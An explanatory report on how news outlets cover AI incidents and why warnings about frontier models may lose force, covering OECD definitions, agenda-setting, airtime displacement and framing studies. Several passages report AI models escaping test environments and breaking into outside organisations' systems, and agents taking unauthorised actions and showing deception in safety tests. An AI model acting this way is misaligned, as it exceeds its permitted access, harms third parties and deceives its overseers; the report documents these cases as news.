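# How the news media cover AI incidents, and why warnings about frontier models lose force

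## What counts as an AI incident, and how one reaches the news

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes harm people, and researchers, officials and company staff sometimes warn that more capable systems could do much more harm. Few people see the evidence first-hand. Analysts at the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, describe news reports as one of the main ways people find out. A warning about a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) therefore usually passes through a source, a reporter and an editor before it reaches the public. One hypothesis, called "dilution" here, is that the warning loses force on the way. Whether this happens, and where, depends partly on what there is to report.

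### Incidents, hazards and warnings

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, which depend first on whether harm has already happened. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

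Psychological harm counts as harm to health, so a conversation with a chatbot can produce an incident. Harm that occurs while a company is still developing a system also counts, even if no customer has used it. A near miss is a hazard rather than an incident. Perset and Aranda place two categories above ordinary incidents: serious incidents, which include deaths, and AI disasters, which disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

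The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a running list that software compiles from news reports, includes an example of each kind from 1 December 2026. Attackers used AI-assisted tools to break into Canadian government networks and compromise 125,000 documents, which is an incident. OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network in Britain, which is a hazard, since no real company was harmed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that advanced AI could set off a worldwide collapse in the value of property, gold and other assets, which is a warning, meaning a public statement that future AI systems could cause serious harm.

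The OECD has no separate category for warnings. Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards, and the monitor labels Aschenbrenner's forecast a hazard. Separating hazards from warnings helps in studying the news, because a hazard is something that happened and a reporter can ask for the record of it, while a warning is something a person said and much of its weight depends on who said it. A language model assigns the monitor's labels, and they do not always follow the definitions. For example, the entry on the simulated network combines the test with the Canadian attacks and is labeled "incident".

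Tests can also produce real incidents. Between April and July 2026, models that the AI company Anthropic was evaluating got into the systems of three outside organisations. The OECD monitor's entry on the case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is labelled an incident because the harm was real, even though the breaches began as an exercise.

### Who brings it out, and what a reporter can check

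That case became public because the company chose to publish it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, had identified all three intrusions by the next day, notified the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. The earliest intrusion dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the company could in effect choose when the incidents became public.

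Reporters had little to check because Anthropic did not name the victims and withheld most of the transcripts. It promised one in redacted form within a week and was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator. The Associated Press story, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), drew on the company's post, a short statement from its testing partner and comment from the head of an outside security firm. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) relied mainly on the same post and partner statement. Neither outlet could have done much more in a day, since the only available account of what the models did was Anthropic's.

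Companies seldom tell investors about AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that companies must make with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Securities law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, so these results are weak evidence about safety reports and blog posts. They do suggest that a reporter who waits for companies to volunteer incidents will miss most of them.

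An insider chooses the timing of a resignation or a leak. The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. A reporter can confirm that such a person held the job and can ask colleagues whether the account is fair, but the evidence usually stays inside the company. A leak of a specific fact is easier to check because a newsroom can ask the company about it. In April 2026 Bloomberg first reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 technology firms. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

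Lawsuits give reporters more to work with. The plaintiff and the lawyers choose when to file, and the complaint is a public document with named parties and specific allegations. Later hearings and rulings provide further occasions for coverage. Families have brought wrongful-death suits over chatbots that relatives, often teenagers, had confided in before killing themselves. The OECD monitor's list for 1 December 2026 includes a suit by parents from eight American states against Google over its Gemini tools in schools, and one by New Mexico against xAI over sexual images of children that its Grok chatbot allegedly generated. A complaint gives only one side's version, but the monitor still classes the Google suit as an incident, with a note that the harm is "at least alleged".

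Outside researchers decide when to publish their findings. A reporter can often repeat some of their work if the product is on the market, but not if the model is unreleased. Time cited one estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Anyone with access to the chatbot could test whether it would make such images, even if the hourly figure was harder to reproduce.

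Official bodies have more power than anyone else to see evidence of an AI incident, but the least duty to share it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reporting laws. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to authorities, but no authority has a mandate to publish what it receives. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers, cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require public disclosure either. A government may therefore hold a report of a serious incident that no reporter knows to ask for. When officials do publish, as Canada did with the breach of its networks, the press gains a source that has seen the evidence and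 has no model to sell, though a government that was itself the victim has its own reasons to be selective.

### Why a test result is hard to report

When an AI incident injures someone, that person or their family can describe what happened, and there may be photographs, medical records and a lawyer willing to talk to reporters. A hazard found in testing may have no victim, no record except a long text log, and no witnesses except people who work for the developer or are under contract to it.

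The reporter also has to explain what the test means, which is harder than explaining what happened. Developers often run such tests with the usual safeguards off to find out what the underlying model can do. A sceptical editor can fairly ask whether the behaviour would ever occur in ordinary use, and the answer may be that no one knows yet. Evaluators outside the companies give reporters a source other than the developers. In August 2026 a British safety evaluation found that AI agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online, and Stokel-Walker reported the finding for *Scientific American* in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

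The limited evidence loosely fits this account. Mengesha and colleagues judge that incident databases, which rely on news reports, contain too many sudden and dramatic events and too few slow or diffuse harms. They also searched one database for 2025 cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the twelve entries, six concerned individual people, three concerned safety tests, and three were composites built on material such as a professional body's warning. So test results do reach the news, at least on a subject where readers already know of real victims. A developer's own announcement can also bring an incident into the news without an outside witness. The July 2026 intrusions had victims but no such witness, and the Associated Press and ABC News covered them within a day of Anthropic's post.

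### Agenda-setting, framing, concern and salience

Researchers who study the separate question of how coverage affects its audience usually begin with *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. The paper tested the political scientist Bernard Cohen's 1963 claim that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

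They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine sources that gave the town nearly all its political news: five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks. They separated major items from minor ones by length and position. On television, for instance, a major item ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the three lead stories.

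The emphasis in the news matched the emphasis among voters almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether people simply noticed news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about that candidate's party.

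This influence of the amount of coverage on what people consider important is called agenda-setting. The 1968 figures are less solid than they look, because each correlation rests on only five main issues and the correlations for single outlets on major items ranged from 0.96 for the *New York Times* to 0.30 for *Time* and *Newsweek*. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove the effect, since press and public might both have been responding to the same events. They answered that voters had almost no other way to observe national politics. That argument applies well to a test inside an AI company, which outsiders cannot see, but less well to chatbots, which many people use every day and can judge for themselves.

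Framing is the selection and emphasis that shape what kind of problem an audience thinks a story is about. It concerns the content of coverage more than the amount. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how their own field moved towards framing as researchers turned from the prominence of issues to the attributes of those issues. Anthropic and ABC News framed the July 2026 intrusions differently. Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the faults lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. ABC News wrote in its headline that the models had "escaped" and hacked three organisations "on their own", although the article went on to give the company's explanation. Readers who stopped at the headline would think the models were out of control and would not learn that Anthropic mostly blamed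 the test setup.

Audience effects include changes in concern, which is how worried people say they are about an issue when a pollster asks, and in salience, which is how high they rank it against other issues. Somebody can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living, health care and crime as the country's main problems. McCombs and Shaw measured salience. Their question asked what voters were "most concerned about", but it also asked for a short list, so voters had to choose between issues. They expected the press to have little influence on how strongly people felt. Agenda-setting therefore gives reason to think that more coverage of AI may lead more people to list it as a main problem, but not that it will make them more afraid of it.

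### Four claims inside "dilution"

People who suspect that warnings about AI are losing force may mean any of four things. First, a warning may get less space than it otherwise would because another story fills the limited news hole (the room an outlet has left after advertising). Researchers call this displacement and can measure it in minutes and column inches. Second, a warning may get its space but change its meaning, so that readers take it for a quarrel between rival companies. Only a close reading of the stories would detect that. Third, coverage may fade before anyone has had time to respond, which shows up in daily counts. Fourth, people may understand the warning and agree with it, but still give AI a low priority when they vote. Polls can provide evidence of this, as can research on whether a "warning shot" (a harmful event short of catastrophe) changes voters' priorities for other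 risks.

Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others, so the sections below test each on its own evidence. In September 2026, warnings about AI led American evening newscasts, which counts against the claim about space but does not settle the other three.

Each claim also needs a baseline for comparison. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately, yet have fallen as a share of all AI news. Whether coverage appears to have grown or declined therefore depends on whether one counts stories or measures their share, and neither measure shows how much attention the risk deserves.

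Some critics think the press over-covers AI warnings. They argue that speculation about future systems advertises the power of the companies that build them and draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. If they are right about the volume of coverage, the claim that warnings get too little space is wrong. Warnings could still have lost force because readers misunderstood them or forgot them within a month.

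## How AI stories lose space to other news

Displacement is the easiest of the four claims to quantify, because airtime is limited and whatever an editor gives to one story has to come from another. An American network's evening newscast lasts half an hour, including advertisements. The GDELT Project, which builds searchable databases of the world's news, measured 66 captioned television channels and found that programming filled 70.3% of airtime on average. At that rate, a half-hour newscast would have 21 minutes for news, close to the 22 or so that the big networks' evening newscasts usually have.

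### The share model

A story's share of a newscast is its airtime divided by the total airtime available for news. The shares of all the stories add up to 1, so a story can gain share from one day to the next only if the other stories together lose the same amount.

Suppose a 22-minute newscast gives three minutes on Monday to a former employee's warning about a frontier model. On Tuesday a war breaks out, and the newscast gives it 12 minutes.

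| Story | Monday (minutes) | Tuesday (minutes) | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0 | 12 | +54.5 |
| Congress | 6 | 4 | −9.1 |
| Prices | 5 | 4 | −4.5 |
| Weather | 4 | 2 | −9.1 |
| AI warning | 3 | 0 | −13.6 |
| Health study and closing feature | 4 | 0 | −18.2 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 0 |

Editors seldom cut every other story in proportion, because some stories can be shortened more easily than others. A weather report still works in two minutes, but a proportional cut would leave the warning 82 seconds. In that time a reporter can hardly explain who the former employee is, what the model did in a test and why it matters, so the editor drops the item. A warning about future systems also has no deadline, so it can be held until Wednesday, but the war will still be taking up airtime then.

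The arithmetic is true by definition, so it cannot show that the war displaced the warning. The editor might have dropped the warning on Tuesday anyway because it had already run on Monday. To show displacement, a researcher has to estimate what the newscast would have carried without the war.

The news hole can also grow for an evening when networks interrupt entertainment for news, though they do not always do so. Fortune (2026) reported that when President Trump gave a 24-minute address in July 2026, Fox's news and entertainment channels both carried it live, while ABC and NBC kept to their regular programmes, which on ABC meant a game show. CNN discussed the speech without showing it live. A big enough event could probably expand the news hole on every channel, and other stories would then lose less than the table suggests.

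### Public arenas and the zero-sum test

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk extended the same idea beyond television in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). In their account, problems compete for attention in many "public arenas", including newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations and campaign groups. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many column inches, a congressional committee has only so many hearing days and staff, and members of the public have limited time, money and "surplus compassion" for troubles outside their own lives. The number of problems a society treats as serious at any one time therefore depends on the capacity of its arenas, not on how many serious problems it has.

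Hilgartner and Bosk describe competition at two levels. Problems compete with each other for attention, and rival definitions of one problem compete for the attention that problem receives. AI can be defined as a problem of lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, the electricity that data centres use or loss of control over future systems. After running a long item on data centres, a newscast's producers may feel that they have covered AI for the day. A warning about frontier models can therefore lose space to other AI news as well as to a war.

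Drama and novelty help a problem win attention, and repetition hurts it, since audiences tire of the same claim in the same words. Attention in one arena can also spread to others. A hearing can lead to a newspaper story, which can lead to a television item, which can give a senator a reason to hold another hearing. So a few problems may take up much of the limited space in many arenas at once, while most get almost none. Hilgartner and Bosk proposed this framework but did not test it, and it is loose enough to fit most outcomes after the fact.

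Jian-Hua Zhu tested part of this idea in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), though he studied how issues compete for the public's attention rather than for space in the news. In his model, coverage of an issue draws in people who had been thinking about other issues, and coverage of those other issues draws people away again. He tested the model on three issues that were prominent in American news around 1990 and 1991: the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit. The data broadly supported the zero-sum view, in which one issue gains attention at the expense of others. However, the test covered only three issues in one unusual period, and a poll that allows only one "most important problem" builds in some of the competition. The results also concern salience, and don't establish whether worry itself is limited, as the idea of a "finite pool of worry" suggests.

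### Disasters during the Olympics

The best evidence that lost airtime has consequences comes from research on foreign disasters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether American television coverage affected the US government's decision to send relief. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would have been misleading, because a severe earthquake would attract both coverage and aid even if the coverage had no influence on officials.

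Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for something that changes coverage but does not affect how much help the victims need. They used the Olympic Games, whose dates are unrelated to when floods or earthquakes happen. They also built a daily measure of "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical evening newscast gave to its top three stories. When a celebrity trial fills most of the programme, news pressure is high and little time remains for a cyclone on another continent.

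They then compared similar disasters that struck at busy and quiet times. Disasters that struck during the Olympics or when news pressure was high were less likely to reach the newscasts and less likely to receive American relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster in the busiest news periods had to kill about six times as many as one in the quietest.

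The Olympic result matters more than the larger ratio for news pressure because the Olympics are much less likely to distract officials directly. Wars and elections keep governments busy, so they could reduce relief whatever they do to coverage. For the Olympics, loss of coverage is the simplest explanation for the loss of relief.

The effect applies to disasters that are only just newsworthy. An earthquake that kills tens of thousands gets on air however busy the week, while a minor flood may not get on air even in a quiet one. Many AI hazards are probably only just newsworthy too, because they have no victims and few pictures. If so, the timing of a disclosure could strongly affect whether anyone hears of it. The link between coverage and government action is harder to apply to AI, because a few officials can quickly decide to send relief with money they already have, while a law on frontier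 models needs months of work and many votes. The result is good reason to expect other news to displace AI stories, but it doesn't show how much the missing coverage affects AI policy.

### Posts from the president

A politician might deliberately displace other news, as the Olympics do by accident. In *Using the President's Tweets to Understand Political Diversion in the Age of Social Media*, Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Jetter and Ullrich Ecker (2020) looked for signs of this in the first two years of Donald Trump's first presidency. They treated Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election as the threatening story, and Trump's tweets about three of his favourite subjects (jobs, China and immigration) as the possible distractions.

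They tracked daily coverage of the investigation in the *New York Times* and on ABC's evening newscast. Each additional ABC headline about it was associated with about 0.2 more mentions of Trump's favourite subjects in his tweets. Each extra mention was associated with about 0.4 fewer references to the investigation in the next day's *Times*. As a check, they repeated the analysis with subjects that posed no threat to Trump, such as Brexit, football and gardening, and did not find the pattern.

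The sequence fits deliberate diversion, and the checks make coincidence less likely. But the tweets weren't randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible. New jobs figures, for example, might prompt a tweet and also give the *Times* something else to write about, in which case the figures, not the tweet, would have displaced the investigation. The statistical controls reduce that problem but don't remove it. The data also can't show what Trump intended. Lewandowsky and colleagues presented the results as consistent with successful diversion. They examined one president, one investigation and two outlets, and said that further study was needed to learn how generally the finding applies.

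Presidential posts still get a good deal of screen time. The GDELT Project's *Tracking @realDonaldTrump 2025-2026 Across CNN, MSNBC/MSNOW & Fox News* found that Trump's social media handle was visible on the three cable channels for about 87.5 hours between January 2025 and June 2026, slightly longer than the word "inflation", at 81 hours. The channels differed widely in how long they showed the handle. On 4 December 2025, Fox News had it on screen for 1,243 seconds and CNN for 100. A post can divert a newsroom from other stories only if the newsroom runs it. No one appears to have tested whether Trump's posts have reduced coverage of AI.

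### Counting the competition in 2025 and 2026

The war with Iran was the most obvious competitor for space in early 2026. The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* reports about 1,980 hours of Iran coverage on CNN, Fox News and MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) from January 2025 to early June 2026. CNN accounted for 897 of those hours, MS NOW for 561 and Fox News for 525.

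The method is simple. Software reads all the text on the screen once a second, and a search counts every second in which "Iran", "Iranian" or "Tehran" appears anywhere. The three channels broadcast for about 37,900 hours in that period, so Iran was on screen for roughly 5% of the time. The search was meant to leave out advertisements. If programming filled about 70% of the schedule, as on the average channel, Iran's share of programming was around 7%. The same search tool gives figures for other subjects:

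| Words on screen | Hours, three cable channels | Share of all airtime |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 8,360 | 22% |
| Iran | 1,980 | 5.2% |
| Immigration and refugees | 467 | 1.2% |
| Gaza | 370 | 1.0% |
| Drones | 113 | 0.3% |
| Inflation | 81 | 0.2% |
| The White House ballroom | 47 | 0.1% |

These figures measure words on screen, not the time a channel spends on a story. A headline about Iran at the bottom of the screen counts in full even while the presenter talks about the weather, and a discussion of the war goes uncounted if none of the words being counted is visible. Spoken and on-screen mentions can even move in opposite directions. The GDELT Project's *Tracing Nixon On Television News Over 17 Years* found that since early 2020 presenters and guests have said Richard Nixon's name much less, while it has appeared on screen more.

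The counts also overlap. A second with both "Trump" and "Iran" on the screen adds to both totals, so both can rise together and the changes need not sum to zero. The table shows roughly which subjects got a lot of coverage and which got little, but it cannot be used to test the share model, which requires each second to belong to one story.

The commentary calls for more caution. The GDELT Project used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to add up the daily counts and explain the peaks, without human checking. The totals for Iran match the figures for the three channels, but the explanations contradict each other. They put the highest point of Iran coverage in June 2025, at about 43,000 seconds a day, and later describe the start of the 2026 war, at about 40,000, as the "absolute peak". The claim that the war pushed several domestic stories off the air completely is also untested. Coverage of at least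 one domestic story, the White House ballroom, reached its second-highest peak during the conflict, around the start of May 2026, after a shooting at the White House correspondents' dinner.

Another experiment suggests that Gemini readily finds stories in graphs. In the GDELT Project's *Using Gemini & Google Web Search To Estimate The Terms*, staff gave it daily counts for the word "Estonia" without naming the word. Gemini identified the subject as James Comey, the former FBI director, and wrote a detailed history of the Comey affair to match the peaks. For Iran, it had the search words, but its claims about which story displaced which are still guesses.

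Watchdog groups that time whole stories produce data closer to what the share model requires. *TV News Networks Waste Nearly 7 Hours* (2026), from NewsBusters, the website of the conservative Media Research Center, reports 411 minutes and 38 seconds of coverage of algae in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool between 14 and 22 June 2026. CNN aired 215 minutes, MS NOW 160, and ABC, CBS and NBC a combined 35. The count leaves out Fox News.

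Nearly seven hours is a modest share of the airtime. By NewsBusters' figure, CNN airs 19 hours of news a day, so the pool took about 2% of its news time over the nine days. NewsBusters argues that the broadcast networks gave the story even more weight, since they air only two and a half hours of straight news a day, but it treats the three networks' combined 35 minutes as if they came from one network. If each airs two and a half hours a day, about the length of a morning show plus an evening newscast, the pool took less than 1% of their time. Still, 35 minutes is longer than an entire evening newscast, and the networks found that time for a story about algae during a month of peace talks with Iran. When a warning about AI gets no time, the reason is partly a lack of room and partly that editors preferred other stories.

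News channels also differ in what they choose to cover, even when they have the same hours to fill and the same events to choose from. On 11 February 2026 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, testified to a House committee. *Cable coverage of Feb 11 2026 House Judiciary Committee hearing*, by the liberal watchdog Media Matters, found that MS NOW showed 3 hours and 39 minutes of the hearing live and CNN showed 2 hours and 36 minutes. Fox News showed none of it live and spent most of its time on the disappearance of a woman named Nancy Guthrie.

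### Climate change as a comparison

Climate change is hard for the news media to cover for some of the same reasons as AI risk. Much of the harm lies in the future, the causes are technical, and on most days there is no event to film. Researchers have also measured its airtime for years. According to Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*, ABC, CBS and NBC aired 505 minutes of climate coverage that year, down from 771 in 2024. Staff searched transcripts for terms such as "global warming", kept segments that were about climate change or discussed it at some length, and timed the video.

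Their evening newscasts accounted for 140 of the 505 minutes, nine of them on ABC. Three 22-minute newscasts a night add up to about 24,000 minutes a year, so climate change received about 0.6% of that time, down from about 1% in 2024.

One big story crowding out climate news does not explain the decline well, because coverage had fallen for three years in a row and the larger war with Iran began only in February 2026. Media Matters points to changes inside newsrooms, above all at CBS, which had led the networks in climate coverage. CBS got a new editor-in-chief in October 2025 and soon dismissed most of its climate team. It had aired 78 climate segments that year up to then, or between eight and nine a month, and aired only seven in the rest of the year. The dismissals may not be the whole cause, since the new editor may have wanted less climate coverage anyway.

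News coverage of a dramatic event does not necessarily address the wider risk. The Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 received heavy coverage, but over one two-day period only two of 59 broadcast segments about them mentioned climate change. Similarly, a newscast might spend ten minutes on a cyberattack involving AI without mentioning what more capable models will be able to do.

An annual date helps a subject get a little more news coverage. On Earth Day 2026, the three broadcast networks aired 33 minutes on climate and the environment, according to Media Matters' *How national TV news networks covered Earth Day in 2026*, although much of that was cheerful nature items and consumer advice. AI risk has no equivalent day, so its coverage depends on product launches, hearings, court dates and resignations.

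### The missing count for AI

There appears to be no count of television airtime for AI comparable with those for Iran or climate change. The GDELT Project searched for Iran, Gaza, drones and the ballroom, but not for AI. Its closest work is *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (April 2024), which consists of a chart and one sentence, covers only one company and is long out of date. Media Matters' *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers* lists the watchdog's work on the subject up to July 2026. Several entries examine what commentators say about data centres, but none has a title indicating that it counts minutes of airtime. *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News*, a dataset for 2022 to 2026, covers how articles framed the regulation of generative AI, not how much coverage the subject received.

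It is unknown whether the Iran war took airtime from AI warnings. The timing of two AI stories is only weak evidence that it did, because the stories differ in too many ways. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model as a precaution in April 2026, when ceasefire talks in Islamabad brought Iran coverage back up to about 32,000 seconds a day. The July intrusions, which had real victims, came to light after the war had passed its peak.

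A proper test would follow the method of Eisensee and Strömberg. Researchers would collect a large number of AI incidents and hazards, rate how serious each one was, and check whether those that became public on busy news days received less coverage than similar ones on quiet days. They would have to measure the airtime given to stories instead of counting words, because "AI" now appears in advertisements, company names and share prices. They would also have to separate warnings from product launches and business news, because a rise in total AI coverage could hide a fall in coverage of risk.

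AI stories can also take space from other news, including major political stories, at least for a few days. Bonilla (2026) reports in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that AI was the top story on all three networks' evening newscasts on 14 September 2026. Three days earlier, a Fox News podcast on the media had put Jacob Coxon's warning in its headline, ahead of a speech by the vice president at the Republican midterm convention and a proposal by Trump to send $5,000 to every adult American, according to the summary by Brothers (2026) in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World*.

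### Does the limit apply online?

Many people now get their news from websites and phones, which have no equivalent of the 22 minutes. A website can add another article at almost no cost. If a war breaks out, the site can publish fifty stories about it and still run the one about AI. On this view, the news hole is a leftover from print and broadcasting.

The objection is right about publication, because a website can add stories without dropping others. If a site runs 100 articles a day, five of them about AI, and a war adds 50 more, AI's share falls from 5% to 3.3% even though all five AI articles still run. Changes in share add up to zero online, as they do on television, but online a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer articles. Anyone who measures online displacement only by share will therefore find it every time a big story breaks, even when no AI articles were dropped.

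Space at the top of the home page is still limited. A phone screen shows only a few headlines at once, and if the war takes most of them, the AI stories move down to where fewer people will see them. Alerts are limited too. Readers would turn them off if editors sent a hundred a day, so each alert about a ceasefire uses up some of the readers' patience. In both cases, an online editor has to choose among stories much as the producer of an evening newscast does.

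Reporters are scarce in every medium, and the web may have made the shortage worse. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of the Media Research Center, lists recent cuts that include about 200 jobs at CNN in January 2025 and 21% of the staff at Business Insider, which publishes online. The list is second-hand and part of an attack on the press, but the climate team at CBS is a concrete example of what such cuts can do. Coverage of AI warnings is especially vulnerable to these cuts because a reporter may need weeks to find out whether a claim about an unreleased model is true. A newsroom that has moved its technology reporter to cover the war can still publish Anthropic's account of an incident within the hour, but it is less likely to discover what Anthropic left out.

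Readers' time is also limited, though it is less clear by how much. Somebody who spends twenty minutes a day on news will read less about AI if fifteen of them go to news about Iran. But a war may also lead people to spend an hour on the news, much as it adds to a network's news coverage when the network interrupts a game show, and some of them will come across an AI story they would otherwise have missed. Lewandowsky and colleagues found fewer references to the Mueller investigation in the *New York Times*, which can publish as much as it likes online. This is weak evidence that stories displace one another even where space isn't fixed, because the *Times* also has a printed edition and a finite staff.

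People who follow AI closely miss little in a busy news week, because they read specialist newsletters and can search for any article. The stories that get crowded out are missed mainly by people who don't look for AI news and see it only when an editor puts it in front of them.

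## How reporters frame warnings about AI

A warning about AI can get news coverage that focuses on something else. If a researcher resigns from an AI company and says that future systems could escape human control, a reporter can report on that possibility, or on the researcher's motives, the company's rivals or the politicians who take up the cause. All of these stories would count as coverage of the warning in a measure of airtime, but someone could watch most of them without learning what the researcher fears.

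Several teams have measured which risks appear in AI news, whom reporters quote and how favourable the tone is. Most of their work covers the years before 2025, so the evidence on how reporters handled the 2026 warnings comes mainly from individual articles.

### Which risks appear in AI news

The largest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They began with links to 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, kept those from national news outlets with a known political leaning, and could download 42,853. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify harms and risks in the articles, summarise each harm or risk, and sort the summaries into categories. The model identified harms or risks in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

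About half of those 16,312 articles (50.6%) mentioned a risk to society. Economic risks, such as lost jobs, appeared in 25.3%, and the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people appeared in 18.5%. A third of the articles (32.9%) mentioned legal or rights problems, mainly invasions of privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%. That category covered human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and systems that work against human interests. It is the closest match to what most warnings about frontier models describe.

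The 7.24% is a share of only those articles that report harms or risks. Existential risks appeared in about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles. That figure is approximate because the model mislabelled some articles. When Allaham and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 1,060 summaries, about 15% of the model's labels were plainly wrong. They also couldn't download three quarters of the articles they wanted, many of which were behind paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news sites.

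*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, examines national and political differences in coverage. It uses 12,385 articles on AI harms from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and seven risk categories from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database. GPT-4o scored 0.90 for these categories on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, up from 0.60 for the earlier set.

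Countries differed most on social, economic and environmental harms, which appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share of articles mentioning misuse by malicious actors ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. About a fifth of American and Israeli articles mentioned failures and limitations of AI systems, but that category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and machines that could wipe out humanity, so there is no separate figure for frontier risks.

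In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied far fewer articles but had people read them. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. About 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, a common topic in the AI debate of the 2010s.

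| | 27 countries, 2022–24 | US outlets, 2022–24 | Three US dailies, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Allaham and colleagues | Allaham and colleagues | Vicsek and colleagues |
| Articles counted | 16,312 reporting harms | 7,893 reporting harms | 208 about AI |
| Extinction or loss of control | 7.2% | 20.0% (includes ordinary failures) | 9% (includes other unforeseen risks) |
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 37.3% (includes environment) | 2.4% (mass job losses only) |
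| Misuse | 18.5% (deception and manipulation) | 31.1% | 10% (crime, war and security) |
| Rights | 32.9% | 20.2% (discrimination and toxic content) | 25% (bias and inequality) |

One article can count in several rows, and the categories differ too much between columns to show a trend. Extinction and loss of control do not rank first in any column, even where their category also includes many other topics. This is evidence against the complaint that apocalyptic scenarios dominated AI news in those years, but it doesn't show that they got too little coverage. The newest articles date from October 2024. The share of coverage about these scenarios has probably risen since, given that AI warnings led American newscasts in September 2026, but there appears to be no comparable count for that year.

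### Industry sources and a cautious tone

Older research portrays AI news as close to business promotion. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues of eight months of reporting by six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to Nielsen in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. More recently, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive, though that subject lends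 itself to positive coverage.

Vicsek and colleagues, by contrast, describe the coverage they read as cautious. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor expressions of disappointment, though disappointment was more common than grand promises. Nine in ten articles focused on what AI could do at the time rather than on its future.

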